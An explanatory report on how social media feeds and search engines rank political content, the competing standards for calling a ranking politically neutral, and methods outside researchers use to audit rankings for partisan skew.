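# Regulating Political Bias in Social Media Feeds and Search Engines

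## How do feeds and search engines rank political content?

Social media feeds and search engines put items in order, and most people look only at the top. "Ranking" means both this order and the process that produces it. In a feed, such as the home screen of Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter), software called a recommender system selects and orders what users see without searching. A search engine such as Google orders pages in answer to a query. An item's position largely determines its exposure, the attention it can expect. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

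Much of this material is political, such as campaign videos, news reports, and arguments about immigration or taxes. People on both the left and the right suspect that rankings favour the other side. Anyone who makes this claim is comparing the exposure a party or viewpoint receives with a baseline, a distribution they consider neutral. People disagree about which baseline to use.

The European Union and the United States approach claims of political bias through different laws. The EU's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries and places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech, which limits how far a law can dictate what a platform shows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection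 law, including the ban on deceptive business practices.

### From post to feed

A platform runs many algorithms; YouTube alone has at least six features that recommend videos (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023, *Auditing Recommender Systems*). The algorithms follow similar steps across platforms. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes these steps in some detail for Facebook, and X (2026) does so in documentation published alongside its ranking code.

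Before ranking posts, a platform selects a pool of candidates, and a post outside that pool cannot appear in the feed. Facebook's system gathers posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, leaves out those flagged for breaking the company's rules, and uses a lightweight model to cut the pool to about 500. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from the rest of the platform. To search that much larger collection, its software turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and those from blocked or muted accounts. TikTok first shows a new video to a small group of users, whose reactions help determine whether it is shown to more people.

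For each candidate post, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways. X's model produces fifteen probabilities, including those that the user will like the post, reply to it, linger on it, or block its author. YouTube's system predicts how long the user will watch. These predictions are based on past behaviour, with the model essentially estimating how people with similar habits responded to similar posts. Predictions about any one person are poor, and Narayanan notes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. Predictions across millions of people are much more accurate, and a political skew would appear at that scale.

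Ranking models can presumably pick up users' political leaning even when posts carry no political label. Models can reconstruct traits such as age or race from behaviour without any engineer intending it, and political leaning also shapes what people like and share.

The system next combines the predictions into one score. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

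The model learns the probabilities from data, but the company sets the weights. On X, likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Companies change the weights often. Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter had already updated its weights file once since releasing its code in 2023.

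X then lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already has one in the feed, and Facebook mixes formats so that a user does not get several videos in a row. Platforms also apply demotions, which lower an item's position without removing it. The strength of a demotion on Facebook depends partly on the poster's record and on the system's confidence in its classification, according to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*. Companies apply demotions at different stages, and Facebook's begin before the final scoring. The system then sorts the posts by score and shows the highest first.

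Small demotions can have large effects, because a post that fewer people see also gets fewer reshares. In a simulation by Narayanan, a 10% cut in a user's chance of seeing a post hardly changed the post's total reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold.

### A worked score

Suppose a news report on a budget vote and a post attacking the politicians who voted for it are both candidates for the same user's feed. The weights and probabilities below are invented.

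| Reaction | Weight | News report: chance | News report: points | Political post: chance | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 8% | 0.080 | 4% | 0.040 |
| Share | 2 | 3% | 0.060 | 2% | 0.040 |
| Reply | 15 | 0.5% | 0.075 | 3% | 0.450 |
| Block, mute or report | −50 | 0.05% | −0.025 | 0.2% | −0.100 |
| **Score** | | | **0.190** | | **0.430** |

The political post ranks first because of the reply weight, although the user is half as likely to like it and four times as likely to complain about it. If the company lowered that weight to 5.4 and changed nothing else, the two posts would tie, and at any lower value the news report would rank first. A demotion that halved the political post's score would leave it at 0.215, still ahead, but a 60% cut would lower it to 0.172 and put the news report first.

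In 2018 Facebook introduced a ranking score called "meaningful social interactions", intended to favour friends and family over publishers, in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. After finding that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight for comments high. Narayanan thinks divisive posts probably gained from this second change too, since provoking people is a reliable way to get comments, but the leaked documents he used do not settle the question.

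### How search differs

A search engine starts from a query, which limits the results much more than a user's history limits a feed. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists the main considerations: what the query means, how relevant a page is to it, how trustworthy the source appears, how usable the page is, and context such as the searcher's location. The most basic sign of relevance is that the page contains the same words as the query, so two people who phrase a question about immigration differently may get different sources.

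Source quality matters more in search engines than in most feeds. One signal of quality is whether other prominent websites link to a page. Google also describes systems that raise authoritative pages and quality journalism, demote low-quality content, and usually show no more than two top results from the same site. Newer pages get an advantage for queries about current events.

Search engines learn from behaviour too. A document from the US antitrust case against Google, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*, describes a ranking system trained on 13 months of user data. Google collects data on which links people click and how quickly they return to the results. It also employs human raters, whose guidelines now list election and civic content among the subjects that need the closest scrutiny. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands YMYL Guidelines To Cover Election, Civic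 Content* explains that Google uses their ratings to check whether its systems work, and that the ratings do not directly change any page's ranking.

Google states that political leanings do not influence its rankings and that its relevance systems are not designed to assess a page's viewpoint. Even with that design, results could lean one way if the sites that count as authoritative lean that way or if one side's supporters click differently, so only testing the results can show whether they do.

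### Removal and advertising

Ranking differs from removal in that followers may still find a demoted post further down, while nobody can see a removed one. Meta's published rules separate content that it forbids from content that it allows but considers problematic or low quality. Removal and ranking do interact, since the software that screens posts for violations may also mark some as borderline, which later lowers their position.

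Demotion is harder to detect than removal. Reach varies so much from post to post that a low view count is weak evidence of demotion, and users sometimes wrongly conclude that a platform has secretly demoted, or "shadowbanned", them.

Political advertising works differently because campaigns pay for placement. Meta runs Facebook's advertisements on a separate system from the one that ranks posts from friends and Pages. Google labels advertisements, displays them apart from other results, and says that nobody can pay for a better position among the unpaid results. X's software uses a separate module to insert advertisements into the ranked feed.

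### Where a political skew can come from

If a test shows that one party's posts receive more exposure than the chosen baseline, at least five causes could explain the difference, alone or together.

A platform's owner may deliberately change how its feed ranks political content. Szymielewicz recounts in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* that Facebook made dozens of temporary changes to its feed before the 2020 US presidential election, including demoting posts that contained keywords about voter fraud. Owners also remove ranking rules. According to Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company removed fourteen demotion rules in July 2025, including the one for posts by repeat violators. These changes do not always have the intended effect. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined a 2016 Facebook change intended to favour personal posts and found that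 Pages afterwards produced more political content, both in volume and as a share of their posts.

Engagement can differ between political camps even when a ranking applies the same weights to everyone. Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) report in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* that in January 2025, the month before the election, politicians of the far-right AfD drew more likes and reposts per post on X than those of other parties. A ranking that rewards predicted likes will lift such posts. But AfD posts appeared more often than their engagement alone would predict, as did posts from the left-wing populist BSW and the conservative CSU. The statistical model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared. An owner's conduct can also affect ranking by changing engagement. Elon Musk, who owns X, began to support the AfD publicly on 20 December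 2024, and in January AfD posts drew about twice the engagement they had drawn between mid-November and mid-December.

Parties also differ in what they post and how much. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) counted an average of 50 videos per AfD account, against around 30 for other parties. A feed that treated every video alike would still show more of whichever party posted more. Hostility towards an opposing group appeared in 78% of AfD videos and 61% of those from the left-wing party Die Linke, compared with 49% overall. In the United States, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found that the leading Democratic-aligned channels belonged mostly to politicians, talk shows and news outlets, while independent influencers were more prominent on the Republican side.

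Outsiders can manipulate recommender systems by using coordinated networks of fake or directed accounts to supply the likes and comments that the systems count as signs of popularity. The best-known suspected case is Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which Călin Georgescu, a Russia-aligned candidate, rose from obscurity to front-runner with the help of a huge TikTok campaign. Romanian intelligence services attributed part of the campaign's impact to foreign interference, and the European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok's handling of the risk.

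Finally, a rule that doesn't mention politics can still affect one political side more than another. If one side shares more misinformation, demoting misinformation will reduce that side's reach more, even when the platform applies the rule consistently. Rules about format can have the same effect. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found that accounts whose posts contained more external links lost exposure in Twitter's algorithmic feed in February 2023, and that the Associated Press and the *New York Times* were among the accounts that lost most. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also found, in an experiment on X, that the algorithm demoted posts by traditional media and promoted conservative content.

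### Why a skew does not show intent

The same Twitter data show how hard it is to infer the cause of a skew. Efstratiou and colleagues compared US users' algorithmic feeds with the chronological feeds (posts from followed accounts, newest first) that the same users would have seen at the same moment. The algorithmic feeds gave right-leaning accounts more exposure, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent.

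When the researchers then controlled for verification, posting style and whether Musk had replied to or reposted the account, the gain for right-leaning accounts disappeared. Agitating content and attention from Musk were associated with higher exposure, and right-leaning accounts had more of both. On average, 30% of their posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, compared with the 48 expected if his interactions had been evenly spread. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure after the same adjustments.

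If an owner's attention brings exposure and mostly goes to one camp, the owner is part of the explanation, whether or not they planned to favor that camp. But the unexplained loss on the left does not establish such a plan, because the study is observational and cannot fully separate the effect of the ranking from users' own preferences.

Later work also leaves the cause of skews uncertain. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's main feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Personalisation would have shown each group more posts from its own side, so the cause probably lies in the system as a whole. It could be a deliberate instruction, a high weight on replies, or right-leaning posts being more engaging. Some apparent skews come from the method of analysis. *Auditing Differential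 Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) applied two methods to the same data and got sharply conflicting answers. Its account-level comparison found no evidence of moderate or large suppression by political stance.

Proof of intent has to come from other evidence, such as internal messages or a rule in the code that singles out a party. Even code can be misread. The code Twitter released in 2023 contained markers for whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican and whether Musk had written a tweet, but Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used them for testing and monitoring.

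### Political opinion as a protected ground

Political bias in a ranking also differs from discrimination against a protected group, meaning people the law protects because of a trait such as race, religion or disability. A test for racial discrimination checks whether people fare worse because of their race, while tests for political bias usually measure how a system treats what people say. A ranking has to respond to content in some way to work.

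Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on "political or any other opinion", as well as sex, race and religion. The Charter primarily binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess how their services affect Charter rights, including the right to non-discrimination.

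US federal civil rights law generally does not prohibit discrimination by political opinion. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion and national origin in public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants, and adds sex in employment. Some local laws cover more, such as the District of Columbia's, which prohibits discrimination by political affiliation. An American conservative who believes that a feed buries conservative posts therefore usually cannot bring a federal discrimination claim on that ground, and has to look to other law, such as the rules on deceptive business practices.

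## What would make a ranking politically neutral?

People who call a ranking biased rarely say which of several standards they are applying. Some standards set the share of exposure that each political side should receive. Others concern how the ranking system treats individual posts, whatever shares result. A ranking can meet one standard and fail another, so opponents in a dispute over bias can both have accurate figures.

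### Counting exposure

Comparing shares requires a number for exposure. Researchers often take one from information retrieval, the field that studies search, in which an item counts for less the further down it appears:

exposure of an item = 1 / log2(1 + rank)

The first position counts for 1, the second for 0.63, the third for 0.50 and the fourth for 0.43. A side's exposure is the sum of its items' values, and its share is that sum divided by the total for all sides.

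Suppose a feed ranks four posts from two sides in the order A, B, B, A. Adding the exposure weights of each side's slots gives A 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 and B 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13. A therefore gets 55.9% of the exposure and B gets 44.1%, although each side has two posts. The table compares A's share with five baselines, using invented figures for posts, votes and interest.

| Baseline | A's share under the baseline | A's actual share minus the baseline |
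|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | +5.9 points |
| Posts published (A wrote 60%) | 60% | −4.1 points |
| Votes (A won 52%) | 52% | +3.9 points |
| Audience interest (55% for A's posts) | 55% | +0.9 points |
| Chronological feed (order A, A, B, B) | 63.7% | −7.8 points |

The ranking gives A 5.9 points more than an equal share, but 4.1 points less than A's share of the posts if A wrote 60% of them.

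The formula is a convention, and the result depends on it. If users looked only at the first slot, A would have all the exposure, and if they read all four slots with equal care, A would have half. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the same curve but note that a platform could replace it with attention measured in an experiment. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that items that stand out visually get more attention than their position predicts, which would matter if one party posted more striking images than another.

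### Equal or proportional shares

Giving each side an equal share of exposure makes sense in a contest between two candidates, where each can expect the same hearing. It works less well in a feed, because one side may have written far fewer posts, or posts that hardly anyone wants to read.

Singh and Joachims studied how rankings divide exposure between groups, and their main example shows why ordering by relevance alone can look unfair. Six people apply for a software job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have scores of 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.80 means that 80% of employers would find that applicant relevant. Ordering by relevance puts all the men first, and by the formula above they get about 65% of the exposure, although their average relevance is only 0.03 higher. Similarly, if one party's posts were slightly more likely to please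 the user, a feed that sorted by score could put them all above the other party's.

Singh and Joachims define three conditions that a ranking could meet instead, and a method for computing the most useful ranking that meets them. The simplest is equal exposure per item:

exposure of A ÷ number of A's posts = exposure of B ÷ number of B's posts

Because this condition compares averages, it matches the "posts published" row of the table. A side that wrote 60% of the posts should get 60% of the exposure. In the job example, meeting the condition reduced the ranking's usefulness only slightly, from 3.819 to 3.803 on a standard measure. But the condition ignores relevance. If the women's scores had been close to zero, it would have produced the same order, with a nearly useless result in roughly every second place.

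The second condition makes exposure per item proportional to average relevance, so a group whose items are 10% more relevant gets 10% more exposure per item. The third makes clicks per item proportional to average relevance. Users click an item only if they see it and find it relevant, so more relevant items already get more clicks at the same exposure. If the items within each side were equally relevant, the third condition would therefore again require equal exposure per item.

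Each proportional baseline has a weakness when applied to politics. Giving each side exposure in proportion to its number of posts rewards prolific accounts, such as the AfD's on TikTok. Spam accounts could also increase a side's share.

A share based on votes is harder to inflate, but it favors parties that did well in the last election and gives a new party almost nothing. It is also little help in ranking posts from ordinary users, who do not stand for election. Polls are more current than past results but add their own errors.

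Audience interest comes closest to what platforms already try to predict, but a ranking also shapes the interest it measures. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for search engines, where a page's high rank may be the result of its visits or the cause of them. Interest can also reflect prejudice. Singh and Joachims point out that the women's small disadvantage could come entirely from 3% of employers being biased against women.

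### Comparing with an unranked feed

A different standard leaves aside the share a side deserves and considers only what the ranking adds. A ranking is neutral in this sense if each side gets the same share of exposure as in an unranked list of the same material, usually a chronological feed:

share of exposure in the ranked feed = share of exposure in the chronological feed

Florida's attempted ban on prioritising candidates' posts comes close to writing this standard into law.

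Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, worked out a version for Twitter search. They scored every tweet from −1 (Republican) to +1 (Democratic), using the leaning of its author, and separated three quantities:

- Input bias is the average score of all tweets that match the query.
- Output bias is the bias of the ranked results. To calculate it, the researchers took the average score of the top result, of the top two, of the top three and so on, and then averaged those averages. Higher positions therefore count for more.
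- Ranking bias is output bias minus input bias.

In the four-slot example, with +1 for A and −1 for B, the successive averages are 1, 0, −0.33 and 0, so the output bias is +0.17. If A wrote 60% of the available posts, the input bias is +0.20 and the ranking bias is −0.03. The results still lean towards A, but slightly less than the available posts do, because the ranking moved them towards B.

The researchers applied this to 25 queries during a week in December 2015 that included a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate. They recorded the top 20 results every ten minutes and collected more than 8.2 million matching tweets as the input. For searches on the 14 Republican candidates' names, the input had an average bias of +0.07, which is slightly Democratic. The ranking shifted this by −0.18, to a Republican-leaning −0.11. For the three Democratic candidates, the average bias rose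 from +0.38 in the input to +0.52 in the results. On average, the ranking moved the results towards each candidate's own party.

Much of the skew existed before ranking. Results for "Bernie Sanders" scored +0.71, of which +0.55 came from the input, and a random sample of all tweets scored +0.3. Someone who expected equal shares would have blamed Twitter's ranking for a lean that came mainly from its users. Sorting by retweet count alone gave similar figures for most queries, so popularity explained much of the skew that ranking added.

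This split is useful because it identifies the part of a skew that a company's ranking controls, but it does not make the input neutral. A chronological feed favours frequent posters and depends on which accounts a user follows, and earlier recommendations may have influenced those choices. A company could match the chronological feed exactly and still show users a heavily one-sided selection.

Neutrality also depends on what counts as exposure for a side. Results for "Donald Trump" leaned Democratic, at +0.29, and a sample of the tweets by Democratic-leaning users criticised or mocked him. Counting mentions would suggest that Trump benefited, while counting authors would suggest that his opponents did.

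### Swapping the party label

Some people think that neutrality concerns treatment and that unequal shares are acceptable if they arise from equal treatment. The matching test is to change only the political label and check whether the result changes:

score of a post from side A = score of the same post from side B

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, describe a similar standard for language models, which they call uniform neutrality. Under this standard, a model should tell people where to register to vote whether they live in a liberal or a conservative state, and should show a similar sentiment when users ask how it feels about Trump or Obama. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also uses paired topics. An AI judge compares an assistant's answers on a left-coded topic and its right-coded counterpart, then rates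 the bias from 0 to 2 and identifies its direction.

The swap test detects the most obvious favouritism, such as a rule that raises one party's posts, but many skewed rankings would pass it. A feed that weights replies heavily treats attacks by the left and the right identically, yet still favours whichever side attacks more. A system can also react to a party's vocabulary or audience without using its name, so changing the label alone would not reveal the bias.

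Real counterparts are also hard to find. Two politicians differ in much more than party, so there may be a legitimate reason to treat them differently. Whoever picks the pairs also decides what counts as equivalent. Researchers can instead compare accounts that are statistically alike, as Efstratiou and colleagues did for Twitter.

### Equal error rates in demotion

Platforms demote posts for misinformation, spam and other faults, and their software makes mistakes. Equal error rates would mean that it makes them equally often for each side. Singh and Joachims describe the general principle, known as equalized odds, which has two parts here:

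- Among posts that follow the rules, the software demotes the same percentage from each side.
- Among posts that break the rules, it also demotes the same percentage from each side.

Software that makes errors at the same rate for both political sides can still demote one side's posts more often. Suppose sides A and B each publish 1,000 posts, and 200 of A's but only 50 of B's break the rules. The software catches 90% of the violations and wrongly demotes 2% of the other posts, whoever wrote them. It will demote 196 of A's posts (180 correctly and 16 wrongly) and 64 of B's (45 correctly and 19 wrongly). Although the software treated both sides alike, A can accurately complain that it had three times as many posts demoted, and B that 30% of its demotions were mistakes, compared with 8% of A's.

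The best-known evidence on unequal behaviour is a study in *Nature* by Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues on account suspensions, a heavier sanction than demotion. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises the study. The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

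The team then compared the news sites that the two groups had linked to before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of laypeople rated them too. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. A misinformation policy that ignored politics would therefore have hit the Trump group much harder.

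Later work also found this difference in behaviour. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used X's Community Notes, which add a warning to a post only if users with diverse views agree that it is misleading. Posts by Republicans received 2.3 times as many flags as posts by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* found that conservative users shared lower-quality news on each of seven platforms.

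These findings show that unequal sanctions alone do not prove bias, but they do not establish that Twitter was fair, and Mosleh accepts that some bias may exist. The *Nature* study measured links and suspensions. Even if the gap between the two political groups was similar on both measures, Twitter's errors could have fallen mainly on one group. The users were also politically active at one moment in US politics, and do not represent conservatives or liberals in general. A test of equal treatment would need to compare how Twitter handled similar violations by each side.

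Even if a company applies a rule evenly, it may still be wrong to have that rule. A company that wanted to hurt one side could choose to punish a fault that is more common on that side, and enforce the rule with perfect consistency.

### Diversity of viewpoints

The standards so far protect parties and speakers, whereas diversity is mainly about whether the audience meets enough different views to take part in a democracy. Computer scientists long measured diversity as variety, for example by how much the articles in a list differ. By that measure, a list about football, cooking and one party's manifesto is diverse, even though it includes only one party's politics. Normative diversity is instead defined by the purpose that the variety should serve.

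Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, set out a typology of recommenders based on theories of democracy, and Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, turned it into measurements. Their Representation score compares the viewpoints that a recommender shows with a target:

Representation = sum over viewpoints of [target share × log(target share ÷ share shown)]

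A score of 0 means the two match, and larger scores mean larger gaps. The target depends on the theory. The last column of the table applies the formula to the four-slot example, using shares of exposure and natural logarithms and assuming that A wrote 60% of the available posts.

| Theory of democracy | What a recommender should do | Target shares (A/B) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow each user's interests | No fixed target | – |
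| Participatory | Reflect the main views in society | 60/40 | 0.004 |
| Deliberative | Give opposing views equal room | 50/50 | 0.007 |
| Critical | Raise views that usually go unheard | 40/60 | 0.051 |

The ranking is close to the participatory and deliberative targets and far from the critical one. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the four theories better and leave the choice to each media company. That seems reasonable for a newspaper's app, whose readers can choose another paper, but less so for a platform that distributes every party's posts.

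The same work includes four other measurements. Calibration compares the recommendations with the user's past reading, and Fragmentation measures how much the news stories shown to different users differ. Activation measures how emotional the articles are, and Alternative Voices compares how often people from minority and majority groups appear. A liberal recommender should stay close to the user's past reading, whereas a participatory one should show users the same topics, even if they read different articles.

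The original Representation score counts the items in a list but ignores their order, a limitation Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) uses a successor called RADio that accounts for position, and *D-RDW* (2025), which presents a news recommender, applies such a score to mentions of political parties. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* (2022) raises a more basic objection, that this literature relies too heavily on liberal and deliberative theory and neglects agonism, which treats political conflict as a permanent and healthy part of democracy.

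Diversity also depends on whether one measures it for each user or across the whole platform. If a feed shows A's supporters only posts from A and B's supporters only posts from B, and the two groups are equally large, each side gets half of all exposure, but nobody sees an opposing view. Fisher and colleagues list a similar form of neutrality, "reflective neutrality", in which a system mirrors each user's leaning. They warn that it could reinforce people's existing biases.

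### More than two parties

All of these tests become harder to interpret in a country with many parties. Equal shares would give a party with 2% of the vote as much exposure as one with 35%. Shares based on votes avoid this, but they produce a separate gap between exposure and votes for each party. Adding up the gaps, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halving the total gives a single measure of the skew, though it doesn't show which parties gained. If three parties won 50%, 30% and 20% of the vote and received 40%, 35% and 25% of the exposure, the gaps are 10, 5 and 5 points, so 10% of the exposure is misplaced. Political scientists use the same method to measure how far parties' shares of seats in a parliament depart from their shares of the vote.

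Damião and colleagues measured search engines and chatbots against several baselines in five EU countries before the 2024 European Parliament election. They sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" and sorted the parties and politicians named in the results into five families, from radical left to radical right. On Google, the radical right's share of mentions was 32 points above its result in the 2019 election, 30 points above its standing in the polls and 17 points above its share of media coverage. The radical right was overrepresented against every baseline, but the gap was about half as large against media coverage as against the 2019 result.

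ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the media did. This is a skew if an AI system should reflect public support, but not if it should reflect the news.

Grouping parties into two camps can hide a pattern. The far-right AfD and the left-wing BSW both received extra exposure on X. Their gains would partly cancel out in a comparison of left and right, but would add up in a comparison of populist and mainstream parties.

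### Who decides what counts as left, right or extreme?

Every test of shares needs someone to sort the material first. Researchers have used several authorities for this, and each involves a judgement. Kulshrestha and colleagues began with Twitter users whom other users had listed as Democrats or Republicans, then inferred everyone else's leaning from the accounts they followed. They classed scores between −0.03 and +0.03 as neutral because that cut-off agreed best with the opinions of paid crowd workers, so those opinions determined which scores counted as neutral.

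The classification of a single issue can greatly change a measure of political balance. For the 2024 US presidential election, Damião and colleagues classified issues by whether surveys showed they mattered more to Republican or Democratic voters. On this basis, 83% of Google's results on election issues concerned topics that mattered more to Republicans. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers left out the economy, which voters of all kinds care about.

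Standard questionnaires have similar problems. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) examined the Political Compass Test, which researchers often use to measure the political leaning of language models. Of its 62 items, 36 were right-coded and 20 left-coded, so a respondent who mildly agreed with everything would score right of centre.

A single left–right scale also has no good place for a party that wants higher welfare spending and less immigration. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of bias in online encyclopaedias, avoids the problem by giving each politician nine scores from V-Party, a dataset of experts' ratings of political parties. This is more accurate but makes "biased to the right" harder to define, since a ranking might favour nationalist parties and disfavour free-market ones.

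"Extreme" is the most contested label, because it can justify demotion as well as describe a position. The large radical-right figure for Google would shrink if some of the parties in that group were counted as mainstream conservatives. Researchers can publish their lists so that others can recalculate the figure. If a regulator drew up the list, a governing party could have an interest in who was on it. Politically balanced panels, like the one that rated news sites for the *Nature* study, are harder to dismiss as partisan, though someone must still decide what balance means. Some labels are also simply wrong, which limits what an outside test can show.

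### Is full neutrality possible?

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann thinks that search neutrality, as people usually describe it, makes no sense. In *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2011), he identifies eight meanings of the term and rejects them all. Treating all websites equally, he argues, would defeat the purpose of a search engine, which people use to tell websites apart. Ranking by relevance is a reasonable aim but too vague for a regulator to enforce. Requiring "objectively" good results would impose someone else's idea of a good result on users. He sees a basic mismatch between search, which involves guessing what different people want, and regulation, which needs an objective standard.

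*Algorithmic neutrality*, by the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023), gives a more formal argument. It defines a search engine that aims at relevance as neutral only if no other value affects its ranking. But relevance has several dimensions. For the query "hurricane", one page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and recount a storm that few people remember, while another might briefly cover Hurricane Katrina. The first is more informative, but the second deals with a more popular subject. Relevance itself doesn't determine how much each quality should count, so the engine's designers have to use some other value to set the weights.

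The user's purpose might determine the weights, since a student and a homeowner in Florida want different things from the same search. Phillips-Brown agrees that relevance varies with purpose, but still concludes that neutrality is impossible. The engine often receives only a few words and, as Grimmelmann says, must guess the rest of what the user wants.

Fisher and colleagues extend the case to AI systems, partly on philosophical grounds. They argue that a moderate position is still a political position, and that refusing to act favours whichever side is already stronger. In their view, neutrality of intent and neutrality of effect are both hard to confirm, because nobody can fully observe a decision-maker's intent or predict all the consequences of a decision. They add that models learn from data and human feedback that contain biases.

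These arguments show that no ranking can be free of values, but they are much weaker against the claim that one ranking can be less partisan than another. Fisher and colleagues themselves reach this conclusion, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, including declining to answer, presenting all reasonable views, treating users alike, and disclosing a known bias. Phillips-Brown also leaves room for criticism by distinguishing two forms of bias: an engine can serve its stated aim badly, or it can bring in values from outside that aim. If its operators bury a report about a scandal because they support the politician involved, users can object without first agreeing on a perfect ranking.

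Researchers can also test approximations of neutrality, once someone has chosen them. Fisher and colleagues asked several language models political questions. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented a range of reasonable views in 99.3% of its answers, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without disclosing it in about 21%. The researchers chose which response was desirable for each kind of question, and they describe those choices as subjective.

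## How can an outsider measure political bias in a ranking?

Researchers outside a platform usually see only what its ranking produces. X has released code, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* points out that nobody can verify it without the trained model and the live data. Outsiders therefore run audits, which *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) describes as feeding a system many inputs, recording the outputs and inferring how it works. Some audits use artificial accounts, some use real people, and some need no accounts.

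### Artificial accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts, give each a political profile and record what the platform shows them. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 accounts on X around the 2024 US presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, thirty followed right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, thirty followed a balanced mix, and thirty followed nobody. Software collected each feed four times a day from 2 October to 19 November, gathering 9.79 million posts in total. The accounts never liked or followed anything they were shown, so that differences between the groups would come from whom they followed at the start.

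This control is the method's main strength, because it lets researchers show that a platform treats one political profile differently from another. The main weakness is how the accounts behave. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) warns that findings from artificial accounts may not hold for real people, who do more than scroll past political posts. More active accounts may also behave unrealistically. In the 2024 audit of X with AI agents, a language model chose each account's reactions and was instructed to like, follow or open replies at least once in every five posts. The researchers set this minimum to give X's algorithm enough to learn from, so it may not match how often real people react.

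TikTok may not record some of this activity. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, asked TikTok for the data it held on their artificial accounts. The viewing histories were almost complete, but most of the likes and follows were missing. Ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. An audit that trains its accounts by liking videos on the website may therefore be training them through viewing time alone. Researchers can at least check whether the training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) examined about 60 recommended videos for each of its 25 accounts to see whether TikTok had learned the intended leaning.

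Accounts are easy to create but hard to keep running. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months reproducing earlier TikTok audits. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the study and fifteen more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that the team could not run the audit there. Researchers can operate accounts by hand instead, but only on a small scale. *Towards transparent recommender systems* (Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025) describes researchers doing this before the 2025 German election.

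### Records from real users

Data donation avoids artificial behaviour by showing researchers what real people saw. Users either request their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers, or install a browser extension that records their feed as they scroll.

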